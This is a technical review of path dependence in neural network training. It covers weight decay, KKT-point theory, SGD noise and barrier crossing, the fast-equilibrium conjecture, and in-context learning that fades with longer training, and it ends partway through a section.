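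The run at (0, 1) can't recover because the loss has almost no effect on a feature whose weights are all small. The loss gradient on each of the three weights is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three have size $\varepsilon$, the loss gradient is of order $\varepsilon^2$ and weight decay is of order $\varepsilon$, so weight decay is stronger once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With only two weights per feature, both are of order $\varepsilon$, and here the loss gradient is larger, so a feature that has nearly vanished grows back. The penalty in that case is $|b_1| + |b_2|$, which falls all the way along the line to (1/2, 0). The second endpoint appears when a third layer is added.

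In this model, the starting weights decide which solution a run reaches. Suppose the three weights of each feature start equal and positive, at $s_1$ for the first feature and $s_2$ for the second. Without weight decay, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its input times the weight squared, which keeps $1/s_1 - 2/s_2$ constant. Weight decay shrinks both features' weights by the same proportion, so a run can never cross the line $s_2 = 2s_1$. It ends at (0, 1) if the second feature's weights start more than twice as large as the first's, and otherwise at (1/2, 0). If the two starting sizes were drawn independently and uniformly between zero and the same maximum, a quarter of all runs would end at (0, 1), the worse solution.

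Longer training widens the gap between a run that fits the data at $b_1 = 0.09$ and one that fits it at $b_1 = 0.11$. After a cumulative decay of about 3.5, $b_1$ is roughly 0.01 in the first run and roughly 0.45 in the second. In linear regression, the same decay would have removed 97% of any difference between them.

A temporary push has an all-or-nothing effect, as Hebbar and Hubinger guessed in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. If someone holds down the first feature for a while and $b_1$ is still above the ridge at 0.1 when the push ends, the run returns to (1/2, 0) and no trace of the push remains. If $b_1$ has fallen below the ridge, the effect is permanent under weight decay alone, though noise in the training steps might still carry a run over the ridge.

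### KKT points, and what theorists have proved about them

All three rows of the table are KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) points. In this setting, a KKT point is a place on the zero-loss set where, to first order, no small step that keeps the data fitted would shrink the weights. It resembles a level spot on a hilly path, which may be the lowest point of the whole path, the bottom of a higher dip, or the top of a hill. In the table, these are (1/2, 0), (0, 1) and the point at $b_1 = 0.1$, respectively. The KKT conditions don't distinguish between them.

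Boursier and colleagues prove that as weight decay becomes very small, the endpoints of training get arbitrarily close to KKT points of the problem of minimising the weight norm on the zero-loss set. They also prove that if the slow phase heads into a strict local minimum, a point with a smaller weight norm than all nearby points on the set, then for small enough weight decay the run stays near that point however long it trains. This holds even if the set has points with a smaller norm elsewhere. The three-factor model meets the conditions of the second result, so a run that heads for (0, 1) will stay near it permanently.

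Neither result guarantees that a run reaches the favoured solution, and they leave out many practical cases. They require a smooth loss, which rules out networks built from ReLU units (neurons that output zero when their input is negative). Without weight decay, they also require the weights to stay bounded, which rules out classifiers that fit their data perfectly under cross-entropy, because their weights grow without limit.

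For classifiers the corresponding theorem comes from Lyu and Li and from Ji and Telgarsky, and Vardi and colleagues take it as their starting point. It concerns training without weight decay on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Once every example is on the right side, the weights go on growing, but the proportions between them gradually settle. The theorem applies to networks without bias terms and assumes infinitely small training steps. It says that these proportions settle at a KKT point of

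$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every example } i,$$

where $\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, $+1$ or $-1$. In words, the network looks for the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. So training without weight decay also has a preference for small weights, though only through the proportions between them.

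That left open whether the KKT point is the best one, and Vardi and colleagues found that the answer depends on the architecture. The KKT point is always the best one in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer linear networks where no two connections share a weight, it is the best one if every hidden neuron ends up with at least one nonzero incoming weight, which agrees with the two-weight version of the example above. In networks with three or more layers where each input has its own channel, the KKT point may not be the best one even if this condition holds.

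Their result for ReLU networks is the most telling, because it doesn't require a specially chosen start. The network has two hidden neurons and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label $+1$. Suppose that at the start the first neuron responds to both inputs and contributes positively to the output, while the second responds to neither. The second neuron then gets no gradient and never changes, so the first has to handle both inputs. At a margin of 1, this requires a sum of squared weights of 8, whereas about 3.9 would be enough if each neuron handled one input. The solution that training reaches isn't even a local optimum, because a small change that made the second neuron respond to an input would allow smaller weights at the same margin. The gap between the two sums grows without limit as the inputs get closer to pointing in opposite directions.

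Vardi and colleagues say only that this start has a constant probability under ordinary random initialisation. For this pair of inputs, it comes up in about six runs out of a thousand if both neurons begin in random directions. Some of their other counterexamples need even more special conditions. In one, a feature's weights start at exactly zero. In another, a three-layer network starts with all its weights exactly equal and keeps two features perfectly balanced forever, though any noise would break the balance. The theorems therefore prove that gradient descent needn't find the best solution, but they give little information about how often real training misses it. Vardi and colleagues describe the results as varying dramatically between settings.

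The (0, 1) endpoint in the three-factor example isn't fragile in this way, since a run nudged slightly away from it will come back. But the model was built to have this property. Learning whether larger networks have stable, separate endpoints requires disturbing their training and seeing where the runs end up.

### Brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang (2026) did this in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, using three small tasks on which networks grok. The tasks are deciding whether two numbers have the same parity, finding the parity of three relevant bits among fifty, and adding modulo 67. They trained all the networks with AdamW on the whole training set at every step.

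In each run, Lin and Wang studied the plateau between when the network fitted its training data and when it generalised. At points 25 steps apart along the plateau, they restored the run's complete state, including the optimiser's averages and the random-number generator. They then changed the weight decay for 500 steps, returned it to its normal value, and let the run continue. They tried ten changes, from −0.25 to +0.25, against normal values of 5.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for the three tasks. This produced 239,260 altered copies of 70 original runs.

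They measured how much earlier or later each copy generalised. They also measured the barrier in test loss between the copy and the original, each taken at the step when it first reached 95% test accuracy, using the same straight-line method as Kwok and colleagues.

Changes to weight decay early in the plateau had unpredictable effects on when the network generalised. A stronger increase might bring generalisation forward or delay it. These changes could also leave a large barrier between the copy and the original. Later in the plateau, more weight decay brought generalisation forward and less delayed it, in proportion to the size of the change, and the barriers shrank towards zero. In the parity-matching run that Lin and Wang show in most detail, this pattern in timing appeared around step 5,000, well before the network generalised, and the barriers dropped at about the same time. On modular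 addition, the barriers were already low well before the pattern appeared. A brief early change could therefore alter which solution the run reached, while the same change made later mostly altered how soon the run reached it.

In the parity-matching example, the run fitted its training data by step 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about step 9,625. An altered copy received at most 5% more or less weight decay than usual for 500 steps. When this change came at the start of the plateau, the restored weight decay then acted for nearly 9,000 steps, a cumulative decay of about 44. Early changes could still leave the two runs with a barrier between them. The old weights can't have survived that much decay, but the run stayed on the side of some ridge where it had ended up, as in the three-factor model. However, Lin and Wang's measurements don't show that the mechanism is the same.

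Late changes leave smaller barriers, and the shorter time left for the runs to drift apart probably doesn't fully explain this. Lin and Wang tested that explanation in three parity-matching runs by comparing changes made at the onset of the ordered regime with changes made 500 steps earlier, then following both groups for several thousand steps. The earlier changes sent the runs in visibly different directions, while the later ones left them on nearly the same path as the original. This evidence depends on a two-dimensional projection of the weight updates in these three runs.

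Two features of the design limit what one can infer. First, Lin and Wang selected their runs for the two parity tasks. Of 1,000 parity-matching runs, 177 reached 95% test accuracy and 105 had the long plateau and sharp jump that the experiment needs, and they analysed the first 30 of those. For the fifty-bit task, they selected 24 of 508 runs. The selected runs may be more delicately balanced than most. The modular-addition runs, which were not screened, gave consistent results across 16 seeds, with low barriers for most of the plateau. Second, the comparison stops at the moment of generalisation. Two runs on opposite sides of a barrier at 95% accuracy might still move to the same valley afterwards, because weight decay continues to change their weights.

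Lin and Wang also repeated the experiment on addition modulo 97, replacing weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The barrier in test loss stayed close to zero for most of the plateau, but a barrier in training loss was present early and disappeared later. So even the conclusion that early changes select a different solution varied with the penalty and with which loss they measured.

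### Persistence when no penalty acts

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, asked whether two networks with different early training come to work the same way internally. He trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from the same weights. One network spent ten passes through the data learning the digits 0–4 and then ten learning 5–9, while the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

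Mutlu compared the networks using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their internal activity. A value of 1 means the same arrangement. His history score is 1 minus the average alignment at two of the layers, so it is zero when the networks agree completely at those layers. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other during the first 10,000 shared updates. When these pairs first met both conditions, their average history score was 0.139, and the two networks still gave different answers to about 3% of the test images.

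For five pairs, Mutlu continued the shared training to 50,000 updates, around 128 passes through the data. The score was 0.153 at 10,000 updates, 0.163 at 25,000 and 0.190 at 50,000. At 50,000 updates, the average gap in accuracy was just 0.18 points, but the networks still disagreed on 2.9% of test images. Mutlu doesn't claim that the difference grows, since with five pairs the rise could be chance, but it clearly wasn't shrinking.

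Weight decay, the most important setting here, was zero, so nothing drove a slow phase. The networks had nearly fitted their data, so only weak gradients and the noise from small batches could have brought the pair together. Even linear regression, which has a single endpoint, would keep a trace of its history forever under these conditions. The result is good evidence that shared data and 50,000 updates don't remove an early difference by themselves, but it doesn't show whether the two networks had separate endpoints or had simply stopped moving. Training the same pairs with weight decay would answer this with little compute.

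Mutlu also reports no pairs of runs that share the same history and differ only in the order of their later batches. Without such pairs, we can't tell how much of a score of 0.19 is due to the order of the tasks and how much is ordinary variation between runs.

To find out what kind of difference this was, he froze each network and trained a new output layer on its internal activity. With 500 labelled images per digit, the two networks' accuracies were within half a point of each other. With 25 per digit, the network that had seen 0–4 first was about one point better, though this could be chance. So both networks had the information they needed, but had arranged it differently. The result also held when the two early stages used the same digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. Five more pairs trained this way matched in accuracy and kept an average score of 0.162.

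Replacing ReLU with a version that lets a little signal through for negative inputs lowered the score at 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, with a drop in all five pairs. This suggests that neurons with no gradient are part of the reason the effects of early training persist, as in Vardi and colleagues' two-neuron example. Mutlu says five pairs are too few to establish this.

The toy two-layer network kept its early boundary for at least 5,000 steps with no regulariser acting. By the classifier theorem, such a network still drifts towards a KKT point, but the drift becomes very slow as the loss falls because the gradients driving it shrink. The boundary might be final, or it might still be changing very slowly.

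### The same features, packed differently

Another comparison is between networks that grok a task and networks that learn it steadily from the start. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, produced both kinds of run with the same data, architecture and regularisation by multiplying the starting weights by a constant. Large constants led to grokking and small ones to steady learning.

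One task was addition modulo 113. In the other, the network sees a 16-by-16 grid of cells, each up or down, and decides whether it comes from a magnet in its ordered or disordered state. The grokked and steady networks learned the same features. In the magnet task, the neurons in the final layer tracked the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring cells disagree. In the addition task, each neuron specialised in a single frequency, as in the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. On a score where 0.5 means one frequency per neuron, the grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the steady ones 0.53.

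The networks differed in how compactly they stored these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues set a growing fraction of the smallest weights to zero and measured accuracy. In the addition task, networks that began with small weights and learned steadily kept their accuracy with many more weights removed than grokked networks did. When they also had a higher weight-decay coefficient, removing 95% of their weights lowered accuracy by 5%, which made them about five times as compressible as the best grokked networks. At that extreme, the pattern of one frequency per neuron was breaking down.

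It is uncertain whether these networks would have become alike with more training. The weight-decay coefficient was 0.00003 in most runs and 0.0003 in the most compressible ones, compared with 1 in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, so weight decay may have had little time to act. The gap in encoding efficiency vanished when the batches grew from 64 examples to 200, and the magnet task showed no clear relation between starting scale and compressibility. In the conference abstract *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton add handwritten digits as a third task. They again find the same features in both kinds of run, and they report efficiency gaps of up to an order of magnitude. The finding that the features agreed is probably more secure than the size of the gap in encoding.

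Networks that solve the same task can represent it differently. Nanda and colleagues' networks, trained from five seeds, all learned to add by angles, but each used different frequencies. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended this result to other group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Their networks all drew on one family of circuits, but which circuits a network used, and the order in which they developed, varied from seed to seed. In the same year, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the algorithm itself could differ. Some networks added two numbers by adding their angles (the Clock), while others used the midpoint between the numbers' positions on the circle (the Pizza). Small changes to the settings or the starting weights could switch a network from one to the other, and some networks ran several copies side by side. Only the effect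 of the starting weights counts as path dependence between runs that later share a recipe, because a change to the settings that lasts throughout training isn't an early difference.

### Where the runs agreed

Set side by side, the results separate by level and by whether any penalty acted on the weights after the early difference.

| Case | Early difference | Later penalty on the weights | Runs agreed on | Runs differed in |
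|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musat, linear model | starting weights | weight decay | weights, and so everything else | nothing lasting |
| Three-factor example | starting weights | weight decay | output on the training example | weights, and output on new kinds of input |
| Lin and Wang, early change | 500 steps of altered weight decay | strong weight decay | 95% test accuracy, by design | often the valley, and timing |
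| Lin and Wang, late change | 500 steps of altered weight decay | strong weight decay | test accuracy and valley | timing |
| Mutlu | order of the tasks | none | test accuracy, to 0.18 points | internal activity, and 2.9% of answers |
| Manning-Coe and colleagues | scale of the starting weights | very weak weight decay | type of feature | how economically the weights store it |
| Toy two-layer network | 100 steps of a penalty | none | training data | boundary between the classes |

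Among the trained networks, only Lin and Wang's combine strong, lasting weight decay with a brief early change, and the differences between them are in the weights. Lin and Wang, Mutlu, and Manning-Coe and colleagues did not test paired networks on kinds of input absent from training, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the three-factor model. Mutlu's pairs come closest to such a test. They disagreed on about one test image in 35, but the test images were of the same kind as the training images.

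## Can the randomness of training carry a run to a different solution?

The run stuck at (0, 1) in the three-factor model stays there because weight decay never moves it uphill, but real training steps sometimes move a run uphill. Each step uses the gradient of one batch, which differs from the gradient of the whole training set because a batch is only a sample of the data. The difference averages zero over all possible batches, and its variance is generally inversely proportional to the batch size. Occasionally, several of these errors in a row point the same way and push a run up a slope that it would never climb using the full gradient.

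Nanda and colleagues, and Lin and Wang, used the whole training set at every step, so their networks had no noise from random batches. Ordinary training has this noise throughout. Whether it can undo an early difference depends on how strong it is compared with the rise in loss between solutions, and on how long the run lasts.

### A process that forgets where it started

Langevin dynamics, which physicists use to describe a particle jostled by the molecules around it, is the simplest process in which noise erases history. The particle rolls downhill while random kicks of equal strength in every direction knock it about. For weights $\theta$ and loss $L$,

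$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ stands for the kicks and the temperature $T$ sets their strength. If the loss keeps rising far from the origin, as weight decay ensures, the probability of finding the run at $\theta$ settles to the Gibbs distribution,

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T}.$$

This formula doesn't include the starting point. After enough time, knowing where a run began no longer helps predict where it is. The time this takes is called the mixing time.

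Under the Gibbs distribution, the time a run spends in a valley depends on both the valley's loss and its volume. Suppose one valley is ten times as wide as another in each of three directions, and the two are otherwise alike. The wider valley has a thousand times the volume, so the run spends more time there unless its minimum loss is more than about $6.9T$ higher than the other's ($\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$).

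*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if its gradient errors had the same variance in every direction and at every point. The temperature would then be $\eta\sigma^2/2B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single example and $B$ is the batch size. Higher learning rates and smaller batches therefore raise the temperature.

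*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant learning rate moves toward an optimum and then bounces around it. This bouncing can erase the effect of where the run entered a valley of the loss, but leaving the valley takes far longer.

### What a barrier costs

To leave a valley, a Langevin run has to climb to the lowest pass out of it. If the pass lies $\Delta E$ above the valley floor, the average wait is roughly

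$$\tau \approx \tau_0\, e^{\Delta E/T},$$

where $\tau_0$ is about the relaxation time, the time the run needs to settle within the valley.

| Barrier divided by temperature | Average wait in relaxation times | Steps, if relaxation takes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 150 | 150,000 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 22 million |
| 20 | about 500 million | 500 billion |

Under such a formula, the height of the barriers a run can cross grows very slowly with training time. A run of 1,000 relaxation times will typically cross barriers of up to about $7T$, and a run a thousand times as long will cross those of up to about $14T$. Doubling the temperature of the shorter run would have the same effect. Because the wait is random, a run that lasts a tenth of the average wait still has about a 10% chance of crossing, so a few runs of that length would lose their early history.

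In the three-factor model, Langevin noise would move a run from (0, 1) to (1/2, 0) far more easily than back. The climb to the ridge between them is about $0.12\lambda$ from (0, 1) and about $0.67\lambda$ from (1/2, 0), where $\lambda$ is the weight-decay coefficient. At a temperature where the first climb takes 22,000 relaxation times, the return takes about $10^{25}$, so noise of that strength would eventually bring every run to the favoured solution, (1/2, 0), and leave it there.

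Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured waits of this kind in three-layer linear networks with 170 weights, where weight decay amounts to the same two-thirds-power penalty as in the three-factor model. The task had two features, one slightly stronger than the other. They took a network that had learned only one feature under heavier weight decay, lowered the weight decay to a level at which learning both was better, and continued training. The network stayed as it was for about 5,500 passes through the data, then abruptly learned the other feature. A network with random starting weights learned both in about 10 passes, and one that began with neither feature took more than 10,000. Noise therefore erased the effect of the early weight decay, but only after about 550 times as much training as the randomly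 initialized network needed.

They then varied the learning rate tenfold, and the logarithm of the wait rose almost linearly with the inverse of the learning rate, as the formula predicts. But the slope of that line implied a barrier of 0.15, fifty times the 0.003 they had calculated for the lowest pass, so the calculated height would have been no use for forecasting the wait. They attribute the gap to the network's many other directions, which the simple formula leaves out.

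Ersoy and Wiesner propose that grokking happens when training noise carries a network from one solution to another. This can't explain every case, because Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without batch noise.

### Noise that fades, and a learning rate that falls

Langevin noise is equally strong everywhere, but training noise depends on how well the network fits its data. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to the network's error on it, so if the network fits every example exactly, every batch has a gradient of zero and there is no noise. According to *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026), SGD with a suitable constant learning rate then converges to the solution of a convex problem without any remaining jitter. Without weight decay, a run on the zero-loss set has no gradient or noise to move it. This may be part of why Mutlu's pairs of networks, which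 had nearly fitted their data, did not move closer together.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, analyze an intermediate case where the variance of the noise is proportional to the loss, as earlier experiments had found in deep networks. The temperature then falls as the run descends, and the barrier between a valley floor at loss $L_0$ and a pass at loss $L_1$ is proportional to $\ln(L_1/L_0)$. If the pass is at a loss of 0.1, this logarithm is 4.6 for a floor at 0.001 and 11.5 for a floor at one millionth. The expected time to escape grows exponentially with this logarithm. In this case, training a network until its loss is closer to zero makes it less likely to leave its valley, and the flatness of a valley matters more than its depth.

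Weight decay stops the network from fitting the data perfectly, so some gradient noise remains. When the pull toward fitting the data balances the decay, the examples' gradients together cancel the decay but still differ from one another. Language models have persistent noise simply because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

A falling learning rate then cools the run. On a half-cosine schedule, the learning rate is half its peak midway through the run and about 15% of it three-quarters of the way through. If the noise otherwise stays the same, a barrier of $5T$ at the peak becomes $10T$ at the midpoint and $34T$ at the three-quarter mark, so nearly all crossings happen early. Even a run that had mixed thoroughly while hot would stay in whichever valley it occupied when it cooled. Azizian and colleagues say that when the learning rate falls to zero, the final distribution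 depends crucially on the starting point and on what happens early in the run. They know of no result that quantifies this distribution.

### Slow drift along the floor

Barriers may matter less than they appear to from these numbers, because Kwok and colleagues, and Lin and Wang, measured them along straight lines between networks. A run can take any route, and the barrier along a curved one may be much lower. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, cite several studies that found simple paths connecting the minima of large networks. If the zero-loss solutions form one connected set, a run could move through it without its loss rising. Whether the run reaches a different solution would then depend on whether anything moves it through the set, and how fast.

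Noise can do this even though its average is zero. Take a valley whose floor runs along $x$, with loss

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12 h(x)\,y^2 .$$

The loss $\tfrac12 h(x)y^2$ is zero wherever $y = 0$, and these points form the floor of a valley whose walls are steeper where $h(x)$ is larger. Noise makes $y$ jitter around zero. The gradient along the floor is $\tfrac12 h'(x)y^2$, and because $y^2$ is never negative, the effects of jitters in opposite directions don't cancel. The run therefore drifts slowly to where the walls are less steep. Both the average of $y^2$ and the size of a step are proportional to the learning rate, so the speed of the drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

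With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001, the jitter settles within roughly 1,000 steps, and the run takes about a million steps to drift an appreciable distance. The number of steps needed to jump between separate basins should grow exponentially with $1/\eta$, so Li and colleagues leave such jumps out of their analysis.

Their theorem describes the drift in the limit of very small learning rates, over about $1/\eta^2$ steps, for any pattern of noise. It assumes that the loss and the set of minima are smooth, and that following the gradient from the starting point leads to that set. The drift begins where plain gradient descent would land, so early training still determines where it starts. As with weight decay, different starts lead to the same endpoint only if the set of minima has a single point where the drift can settle.

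Li and colleagues prove that noise can carry a run to a different solution in one model, a form of linear regression that uses squares of weights as its coefficients and in which only $\kappa$ of $d$ inputs matter. They add label noise, which randomly disturbs the right answers at each step. Even from very large starting weights, the run then drifts to the solution that generalises well, and it needs a number of examples proportional to $\kappa \ln d$. Without noise, gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number proportional to $d$. The noise therefore erases the influence of the starting scale. But the researchers added this noise themselves, and unlike batch noise, it does not vanish where the network fits the data.

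Das and colleagues use a similar measure for the noise in their image classifiers, the sum of squared learning rates divided by the batch size. This helps explain why 5,000 passes through the data at a low learning rate did no more than 300. The extra passes increased the measure about 17-fold, while a tenfold higher learning rate would have increased it 100-fold. With batches of 16 images, the higher rate cut the accuracy gap between starting scales from 22.8 points to 9.7. With batches of 128, where the measure is 64 times smaller for the same number of passes, the gap fell only from 26.5 points to 23.8. A higher learning rate changes more than the noise, so these results don't isolate the drift as the cause.

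### Theorems about endless runs

The Gibbs distribution is exact for Langevin dynamics but only an analogy for SGD. Azizian and colleagues proved a version for SGD itself, with a small constant learning rate $\eta$. The points where the gradient of the loss is zero fall into separate groups, and over an endless run, the share of time that SGD spends near each group is roughly proportional to $e^{-E/\eta}$. The energy $E$ depends on the loss and the noise, and measures how hard the group is to reach from the others. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, $E$ is $2/\sigma^2$ times the loss, which recovers the Langevin result. If the noise is uneven, the run may spend most of its time somewhere other than the lowest point.

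The theorem requires a smooth loss and some noise in every direction at every point. Batch sampling can't provide that noise in a network with more weights than training examples, because the gradients of $N$ examples can vary around their average in at most $N-1$ directions. Where the network fits the data exactly, they don't vary at all. The theorem also doesn't establish how long SGD takes to approach these proportions.

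*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) estimates a related time under similar assumptions. The average number of steps before SGD first gets close to the global minimum is about $e^{E(x)/\eta}$, where the energy $E(x)$ now depends on the starting point $x$. The team tested this on a two-dimensional surface with three valleys in a row, using 500 runs at each learning rate. All runs began near the middle valley, and the lowest valley was on one side of it. Some runs went straight to the lowest valley, but others first fell into the valley on the other side, which was deeper than the middle one, and the time they took to climb out made up most of the average. The average time therefore depends on the worst trap that a run can easily fall into, even if that trap isn't on the way to the global minimum.

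The time to first reach a global minimum can be much shorter than the mixing time. If every valley in the landscape reaches the global minimum, the energy barrier is zero and the wait is no longer exponential. Some networks satisfy this under certain conditions. But large networks have many global minima, and reaching one of them is only the fast phase. Reaching one quickly doesn't show that noise can then carry the run from one zero-loss solution to another.

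### The fast-equilibrium conjecture

A network's behaviour may stop depending on early training much sooner than its weights do. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, studied networks with normalisation layers, which rescale signals so that multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Only the direction of those weights affects the output, and their length determines how far each step turns them. Gradient noise lengthens the weights and weight decay shortens them. Li, Lyu and Arora calculate that these two effects balance after a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, whatever the initial length, as long as the overall strength of the noise stays roughly constant.

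Li, Lyu and Arora conjecture that two populations of runs that begin from different distributions of weights will come to behave alike if both train with the same constant learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay coefficient $\lambda$. After about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the networks' outputs on any given input should have nearly the same distribution in both populations. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.0005, that is 20,000 steps, the point at which cumulative decay reaches 1. A Langevin analysis gives an upper bound on the time for the weights' distribution to settle, and that bound grows exponentially with $1/\eta$. Li, Lyu and Arora did not prove the conjecture, and they point out that it fails for some starts, such as a network whose neurons are all dead.

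To test this, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits under three schedules, with 500 runs each. The schedules differed for 80 passes through the data and then had the same product of learning rate and weight decay. From then on, the average errors agreed. The measured difference between the distributions of predictions shrank as they included more runs, as expected if the underlying distributions were the same. On CIFAR-10, they trained a larger network under five random schedules for 500 passes and then under a common one. All five versions reached similar accuracy, and after a final cut in the learning rate they scored about 95% on new images. They also disturbed trained networks and found that the time to recover was almost proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

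The weights did not mix in the same way. Averaging the weights of two networks saved at different times in the same run improved test accuracy by about 2 points, while earlier studies had found no benefit from averaging networks with different starting weights. This suggests that each run stayed in its own region of weight space throughout, even when it was ten times longer than usual.

Later work has proved parts of this picture. Azizian and colleagues summarise two results for networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Wang and Wang showed that a continuous-time approximation of SGD converges to a Gibbs distribution when the noise is constant, even if it is uneven across directions. A second group led by an author named Li showed that SGD itself settles quickly when it is already close to a set of minima. This result supports fast forgetting within one such set, but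 doesn't explain how a run would get from one set to another.

Standard schedules also end before the network reaches equilibrium at the final learning rate. When the learning rate drops tenfold near the end of training, the timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ becomes ten times longer, and people usually stop soon afterwards. If the conjecture is right, the finished network reflects the last equilibrium it reached and a short descent from there.

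### Many runs and a single run

Li, Lyu and Arora compared populations of networks, and two populations can match even if no single run forgets anything. Suppose each network has an even chance of learning to sort objects by colour or by shape, and the choice is fixed within the first hundred steps. Two populations trained on different schedules would each contain half colour-sorters and half shape-sorters. Their outputs on any input would have identical distributions, yet the first hundred steps would determine which rule each network used. A better test would be to copy one half-trained network many times, train each copy on its own order of batches, and check whether the distribution of the copies' outputs comes to match that of the whole population.

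The same gap affects a result that people often cite as evidence of low path dependence. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues estimated how often SGD finds each possible function when it trains a network to zero error. They compared this with the Bayesian posterior, which is how often one would get each function by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities correlated well. SGD mostly found a tiny fraction of the possible functions, and these also had high probability under random sampling. They concluded that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like a Bayesian sampler, and that it is not the main source of the networks' preference for simple functions.

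This is good evidence about typical starts, because if a few similar functions account for nearly all the probability, most seeds will give similar networks. But it doesn't show that training erases the effect of the start. Suppose 80% of random starting weights lie in a region that leads to function A, 20% lie in a region that leads to function B, and no run crosses between the regions. SGD would find A 80% of the time. If random sampling also gave A 80% of the time, the two would agree perfectly even though the start decided every outcome. The comparison also can't show what happens after a deliberate push, because it samples only the starts that ordinary initialisation produces.

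A preference for simple solutions can't fill this gap either, as one commenter argued in the forum debate about path dependence. In the path-independent analysis, training ends at whatever behaviour best balances low loss against simplicity, wherever it began. But if training first minimises the loss and then moves to a preferred state among the minima, the preference only breaks ties, so the final behaviour is guaranteed only to minimise the training loss.

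At a Langevin equilibrium, a run can be more likely to be in a wide minimum than in a narrower one with lower loss. A run far from equilibrium, like the one stuck at (0, 1) in the three-factor model, can settle only in a minimum it can reach.

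## Do solutions that look settled change when training goes on?

A network whose accuracy has stopped changing may still be changing in ways that accuracy does not yet show. In grokking, a network stays at a poor solution for a long time and then switches to a good one. Some networks have instead lost a useful ability, or much of their accuracy on new data, when researchers kept training them with the same data and recipe.

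### An ability that appears and then fades

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Developers tend to assume that once a model acquires this ability, called in-context learning, it keeps it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using a task that a network can solve in two ways.

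Their network reads eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then labels a ninth image. The standard version uses 1,600 characters with 20 images of each. Three of the eight images always show the same character as the ninth, so the network can find a match and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Each character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can instead memorise the labels, which the researchers call in-weights learning.

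Two tests separate these strategies. One randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each sequence, so memorised labels do not help and a network that ignores the context scores 50%. In the other, none of the eight images shows the ninth character, so the network cannot copy its label from the context.

In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained networks on this task for 500,000 steps, and in-context learning looked stable. Singh and colleagues later trained 12-layer transformers for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked after step 500,000 and then gradually disappeared, while accuracy on the test of memorised labels slowly rose. The network already labelled every training sequence correctly, and its training loss kept falling throughout. This was a sign that training had not finished, but a developer would have taken the falling loss as improvement.

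Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the fading of in-context learning. Using 12,800 characters slowed the fading, and so did making some characters much more common than others, as words are in ordinary text, but neither change stopped it. When the mix of characters was even more uneven, in-context learning never appeared.

Singh and colleagues changed the outcome by adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, which acts much like weight decay. With a moderate penalty, in-context learning no longer faded in the time they tested. Instead, the use of memorised labels appeared briefly and then faded. They infer that in-context learning is the solution with smaller weights. When the penalty coefficient was above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but those networks never learned to use memorised labels either, so the penalty was probably too strong for both strategies.

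So the strategy that prevailed late in training depended on the penalty, with the data and architecture unchanged. In the arithmetic experiments, weight decay removed a solution that failed on new examples. Here, both strategies solve the training task, and without a penalty the less flexible one has a slightly lower loss.

The fading seems to come partly from competition for space inside the network. Wider networks, whose layers pass more numbers to one another, reached a higher peak of in-context learning and lost it more slowly. Width probably does not make in-context learning itself easier, since it gave no consistent benefit to networks trained on sequences that only in-context learning could solve, though it did help networks that could only memorise. Penalising only the weights of the layers that earlier work had linked to stored facts reduced the fading, but penalising only those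 of the attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, did not prevent it.

### Two strategies that share a part

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the mechanism in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and only two labelled images in its context. In-context learning and the strategy that replaced it coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, or roughly steps 100,000 to 600,000.

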